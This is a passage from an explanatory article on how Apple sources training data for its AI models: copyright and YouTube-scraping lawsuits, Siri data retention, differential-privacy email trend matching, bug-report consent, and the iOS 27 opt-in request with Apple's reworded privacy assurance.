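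Authors could not have used any web rule to refuse this. But Apple may find it easier to defend than the use of pirated copies, because the judge in the Anthropic case accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. That ruling does not bind Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Apple's case.

In December 2026 each side still had to hand over evidence, a process that gives the authors' lawyers a view of Apple's training data that other outsiders lack. Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms representing the authors, gives 30 April 2027 as the deadline for gathering facts and 3 December 2027 as the date of a hearing on whether the judge can decide all or part of the case without a trial. Both sides have proposed that the court decide the question of fair use before it considers whether the authors can represent other copyright owners, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In response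 to Judge's suggestion, Apple and Hendrix authors propose case schedule* (2026).

Besides money, the authors want the court to order the destruction of infringing models and of the book copies in Apple's libraries. This would go further than the web opt-out, which cannot undo past training.

Other claims are at an earlier stage. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reported that a judge ruled that the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers must pursue Apple separately from the other AI companies they had sued. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reported that a shareholder has also sued Apple's executives and directors, alleging that they knowingly built its AI on copyrighted work and exposed the company to lawsuits.

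### The YouTube creators' lawsuit

The third major dispute is over the videos themselves, not just their subtitles. On 3 April 2026, the companies behind the channels h3h3Productions and Golfholics, together with Matt Fisher of MrShortGame Golf, sued Apple in the same federal district. ClaimDepot's *Class action alleges Apple secretly scraped and trained its AI on YouTube* says the suit targets a video-generating model, so the suit does not concern the language models at the centre of the authors' case.

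The creators cite Apple's own research papers as evidence that it used some of their videos. Android Authority's *Apple sued for allegedly scraping 70 million YouTube videos* (2026) identifies the dataset at issue as Panda-70M, an index of millions of YouTube clips. The creators allege that Apple downloaded the videos and rotated its internet addresses to get around YouTube's defences, according to reports collected in Tsai's *Apple Scraping YouTube for AI Training Data* (2026).

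The plaintiffs' only claim is under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. The case therefore depends on how Apple obtained the videos, not on whether training is fair use.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit around the beginning of July. According to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026), it argued that anyone can watch the videos: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." On this view, YouTube's measures may hinder downloading but do not meet the law's requirement that they control access. Apple also argued that YouTube's terms of service allowed it to access the videos. A request for dismissal tests whether the complaint would succeed if its facts were true, so in making these arguments Apple neither admitted nor denied downloading anything.

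Nobody appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. If the court accepts Apple's reading, creators who post openly on YouTube could not use this part of the law to stop companies from downloading their videos for training. They might still be able to sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

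## Has Apple begun to train on data from its users?

Apple has begun to ask users for permission to train on their data. Since 14 September 2026, it has asked anyone who turns on Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27, to share audio and text that it can use to improve its foundation models. Apple does not appear to have announced a model trained on this material, so collection has started but training may not have. Three older programmes also use customers' data, but they differ in what Apple keeps, whether people have to agree first, and which models Apple improves with the results.

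| Programme | What Apple keeps | On by default? | What Apple improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, standard terms | Text of Siri requests and some related data | Yes | Siri, Search, Voice Control, Translate, speech recognition |
| Siri, with "Improve Siri and Dictation" on | Also audio, dictated text and translations | No | The same |
| Aggregate trends (April 2025) | Noisy signals about emails and image prompts | No, comes with Device Analytics | Apple Intelligence, through synthetic data |
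| Bug reports (April 2025) | The report and its attachments | Applies to every report, with no opt-out | Apple Intelligence and other models |
| "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" (September 2026) | Audio and text from Siri, Dictation and Translate | No | Foundation models, Siri, Dictation |

### Siri transcripts and recordings

Under the terms in Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 11 February 2026, the company stores transcripts of Siri requests by default, even if the user has never agreed to help improve Siri. The transcripts include anything a person asks Siri to look up. Apple may keep them for up to two years and use them to fine-tune several models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Apple also stores the type of request, whether it succeeded and, if the user lets Siri use location, roughly where the device was. Staff may review some of the transcripts.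 The terms list no way to refuse this storage and still use Siri.

If a device doesn't process Siri audio and dictation itself, it sends them to Apple's servers, but Apple doesn't store either unless the user opts in. Apple does store transcripts by default, which is another exception to Federighi's "never stored" claim.

When someone sets up a device, Apple asks whether to turn on an optional setting called "Improve Siri and Dictation". According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, a person who agrees lets the company store audio and text from Siri, Dictation and Translate, along with Siri's replies and the links the person opens from its search results. This includes requests that Siri passes on to ChatGPT. Apple may keep this data for two years, and may keep whatever its reviewers have examined for longer. Only Apple employees may listen to audio, but "graders", whom Apple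 doesn't describe further, may read transcripts. Reviewers may also see the names of a person's contacts or installed apps if they are relevant to the request.

The legal terms allow Apple to store "all of your interactions", but *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, an Apple guide for ordinary users, mentions only "samples". The terms are a more reliable statement of what a person is agreeing to.

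Apple attaches a random identifier to this data instead of the user's name or account, and the device changes the identifier several times an hour. This makes it hard to assemble one person's requests into a profile, but it does not anonymise what the person said. A recording of "text my sister Anna that the biopsy is on Tuesday" still contains a voice, a name and a medical fact.

Apple does not describe the models it fine-tunes this way, such as those for Siri and speech recognition, as foundation models, so the assurance does not cover them. The distinction became less clear in June 2026, when Apple introduced a foundation model that also handles dictation on its most capable devices. On those devices, improving Dictation could mean improving a foundation model. Apple's October 2026 terms for the older setting still refer only to "automatic speech recognition models", which may or may not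 include the new model.

### Learning from emails without collecting them

In April 2025, Apple described a way to make its synthetic training data resemble real messages without reading anyone's mail. It relies on differential privacy, which adds random noise to reports to show group trends while hiding each person's data. Apple had used the method for almost ten years, for example to find popular emoji, according to heise's *Faulty Apple Intelligence*.

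MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* explains the procedure for email:

1. Apple generates artificial emails on common topics, such as an invitation to play tennis at 3 pm.
2. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length.
3. It sends these embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share Device Analytics, Apple's optional usage reports.
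4. Each device computes embeddings for a sample of its owner's real emails and finds which artificial one is closest.
5. The device reports its choice in a form protected by differential privacy. The real emails stay where they are.
6. Apple adds up the reports from all the devices and learns which artificial emails were the most typical. It can use these to generate training or test data, or as a starting point for better examples.

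Apple wants to know which descriptions are popular among people who use Genmoji, the custom emoji created by typing a description. The devices also add noise to this data before sending it, and Apple has designed the system to pick up only descriptions that hundreds of people have used.

A simple calculation shows how noisy answers can still reveal a trend. Suppose Apple wants to know how many people have asked for a dinosaur on a skateboard, and each device gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. These numbers are an illustration, not Apple's settings. If *p* is the true share of devices with that prompt, the expected share of "yes" reports is:

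0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

If 30 per cent of the reports are "yes", then *p* = (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.10, so about 10 per cent of devices really have the prompt.

Apple would learn little about any one owner from this. Of 100 devices, 10 have the prompt. On average, 7.5 of those report it, but so do 22.5 of the 90 without it, so three-quarters of the people whose devices report the prompt never typed it.

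The noise averages out only over a large group. With 1,000 devices, the estimate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, and with a million, about 0.2 points. Even then, random error would typically shift the estimated number of users by several hundred, so Apple could not detect a phrase that only one family used.

Differential privacy limits how much any report can depend on one person's data. In the example, a "yes" is three times as likely from a device that has the prompt as from one that doesn't (0.75 divided by 0.25). A smaller ratio gives better protection. If the device answered the same question twice with fresh noise, two yeses would be nine times as likely, so the protection also depends on how often Apple asks. Neither MacRumors nor heise reports the ratio or the limits Apple chose.

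Participants in a Privacy Guides forum discussion, *Apple details on-device Apple Intelligence training system using user data*, disagreed about whether this amounted to training on user data. One summarised it as the start of such training and advised others to switch off analytics. Another called that misleading because the device sends only a signal about which artificial email was closest. The second description is more accurate, since the phone compares emails but doesn't train a model on them, and no customer's email enters the training data.

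Customers' emails still influence which artificial examples Apple uses. Apple repeated the assurance in its account of the method, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two. In its January 2026 disclosure, Apple made the narrower point that it can learn from these trends "without collecting individual user data or content". That is a good defence of the method, but Apple's assurance is that it does not use private data when training. The method does use private data, on the owner's phone, to decide what the training data should look like. Each person probably loses very little privacy as a result.

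Apple's case is weaker on consent. Only people who share Device Analytics take part, and they can leave by turning off "Share iPhone Analytics" in the privacy settings. But many people had accepted that setting before Apple added the new use to it, and neither report mentions Apple asking them separately. Someone who agreed in 2022 to send usage statistics could have had her phone compare her emails with Apple's artificial ones in 2025. Apple began with Genmoji in test versions of its software, planned to add email soon afterwards, and intended to extend the method to Image Playground, Writing Tools and other features.

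### The dispute over bug reports

That same week, developers noticed a change in the app they use to report faults to Apple. When they attached diagnostic files, they now saw a privacy notice that Apple might use the submission for purposes such as "training Apple Intelligence models and other machine learning models". AppleInsider reported that developers could refuse only by not filing the report.

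The developer who drew attention to the notice once worked on developer tools at Apple. In heise's *Developers annoyed*, he calls this blanket consent "extremely shitty behavior", because developers volunteer sensitive data to help Apple fix its products. James Thomson, who makes the calculator app PCalc, said he would probably stop reporting bugs. Many developers already resented the reporting system because Apple often left even detailed reports unanswered.

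The notice is quite different from the differential privacy programme, although AppleInsider treated it as part of that programme. With email, the phone keeps the content and sends Apple a noisy signal, whereas a bug report gives Apple the files themselves, including system logs that can easily contain personal information. The quoted notice does not limit Apple to aggregate trends.

This makes the notice harder to reconcile with the assurance than the email method is. In April 2025, the assurance had no exception for people who consented. Apple could argue that a developer who files a report is acting as a tester rather than an ordinary user, or that the data stops being private once she chooses to send it. Neither argument is absurd, but a person reading the assurance would not guess either one. But Apple only reserved the right to train on the reports, and there is no public evidence that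 it has done so.

Apple has a similar arrangement for complaints about its AI features. People can use the "Report a Concern" button to send feedback, which may include photos, messages and emails, and Apple may train models on it. In this case, they can review the report and remove any attachment before sending it. Apple explains this on a public support page, which is fairer than notifying developers as they are about to report a fault.

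### The iOS 27 request

Apple's request in September 2026 is the first to mention the foundation models and to reach ordinary iPhone owners. Miller (2026) quotes the screen, titled "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. Apple asks permission to "collect and use your text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation, and Translate", and users can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

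Apple also asks for consent from people who had agreed to the older setting, as iMagazine's *iOS 27 pyta ponownie o zgodę na udostępnianie danych* (2026) points out. They can reconsider now that the purpose has changed. Apple does not seem to have offered that choice to people who shared Device Analytics in 2025. The screen appears only when someone turns on Siri AI, which was not officially available everywhere at launch. People without Siri AI presumably remain under the older setting, which would explain why Apple still publishes terms for it.

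The safeguards resemble the earlier ones. The device labels the data with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the person's Apple account or email address. Apple promises not to sell the data or build marketing profiles from it, and says it takes steps to remove personal details. In the reported text, Apple does not explain how it finds those details in a recording or how many it expects to miss.

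People may also examine the material. AppleInsider, in a passage quoted by Tsai, found a reference to "review personnel" in the new privacy text but could not tell whether they were employees or contractors. The older terms are clearer, at least for audio. Reports on the new request also give no retention period. Apple may apply the same two years, but people deciding whether to agree can't be sure of that.

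A user who changes her mind can turn off "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" in Settings, under Privacy & Security and then Analytics & Improvements. This should stop future sharing, but it's less clear what happens to data she has already shared. Apple protects her privacy by not linking recordings to accounts, but this means it may be unable to find hers and delete them. Changing the setting also wouldn't alter a model that Apple had already trained.

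Apple's request also affects people who never see it. Translate can record both sides of a conversation, although only the phone's owner has answered the request, and a dictated message may describe someone else's health or finances. Any service that learns from conversations has this problem, but it matters particularly for Apple, whose software chief said in 2024 that the company never wanted to use what people keep in their messages and emails. Apple can receive the text of a message a user dictates, though it will not take messages from her mailbox.

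### Reversal or new purpose?

Critics saw the request as a break with Apple's earlier position. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) argues that Apple "realistically needs customer data" to make Siri AI work well, after years of assuring customers that it did not. AppleInsider linked to a Heise article whose headline called the change a "backflip". Miller, more calmly, stressed that Apple would collect the same types of data as before from people who agreed, and that the only change was that it would now also train its foundation models on the data.

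Miller is right about the types of data, but this is a weak defence of the assurance. Apple's promise was about how it used people's data when it trained one kind of model, so the change that matters is a change of purpose. Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (January 2025) had said that the company kept audio only from people who opted in to help improve Siri, and used it "solely for that purpose". The same types of data may also now include more personal information, because people who once asked Siri to set timers may tell a conversational assistant much more about themselves.

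AppleInsider read the old wording correctly, which had no exception for people who agreed. The request was unexpected after Federighi said "we don't need to", but it doesn't prove that Apple can't build a good assistant without customers' data. Apple may only have concluded that real conversations would improve the assistant faster than studies, purchased recordings and synthetic examples.

Apple's best defence is that people have to agree first. MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* contrasts this with AI companies that store every conversation and mention it in the small print. Anyone who declines keeps the protection they had before, and if few people agree, Apple will have little to train on. This answers the charge that Apple is secretly taking its customers' data, but not the charge that it changed its position, since in 2024 it said its models weren't trained on users' data and didn't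 present this as a choice for each user.

The screen's design also affects how freely users consent. MacTechNews noted that the button to agree is blue and prominent, while the button to decline is grey and sits below it. "Not Now" also suggests that Apple will ask again, and there is no "Never" option. These are common ways to nudge people to agree, although a user can still refuse with one tap and keep Siri AI. Consent settings can also fail. Tsai's blog lists an earlier post, from February 2022, about a bug that opted users back in to sharing Siri recordings.

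### The reworded assurance

Apple changed its public promise at about the same time. According to MacTechNews, the company's June 2026 post on its new models included the assurance without exceptions until the end of August. Apple then added a clause that reads roughly "unless you explicitly choose to improve them" (translated from MacTechNews' German version). MacTechNews reported the change on 14 September, so Apple made it in the two weeks or so before Siri AI's public release.

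The new wording is more accurate, and Apple deserves some credit for changing it before most people saw the request. But Apple edited an existing post, so readers who had seen the original in June had no reason to look again. MacTechNews reports the change only for that post, but Apple had also published the unqualified sentence in its January disclosure and on its support page about web crawling.

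MacTechNews also cites a version of the dataset disclosure dated 9 September and links its passage on "aggregated" information to the new request. That passage was already in the January version and concerns people who share Device Analytics. It describes the noisy-signals method, in which Apple does not collect individual content. Under the iOS 27 setting, Apple collects the recordings and text themselves, so the older passage does not describe what happens after a user taps "Share Audio and Text".

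The added clause fits the iOS 27 request well, because a person who taps that button has made an explicit choice about the models. It fits bug reports less well, because a developer who submits a crash log has chosen to report a crash and accepts the training only because Apple offers no way to report it without that.

Federighi does not appear to have commented publicly on the request or on the new wording, and reports on the launch rely on Apple's written text.
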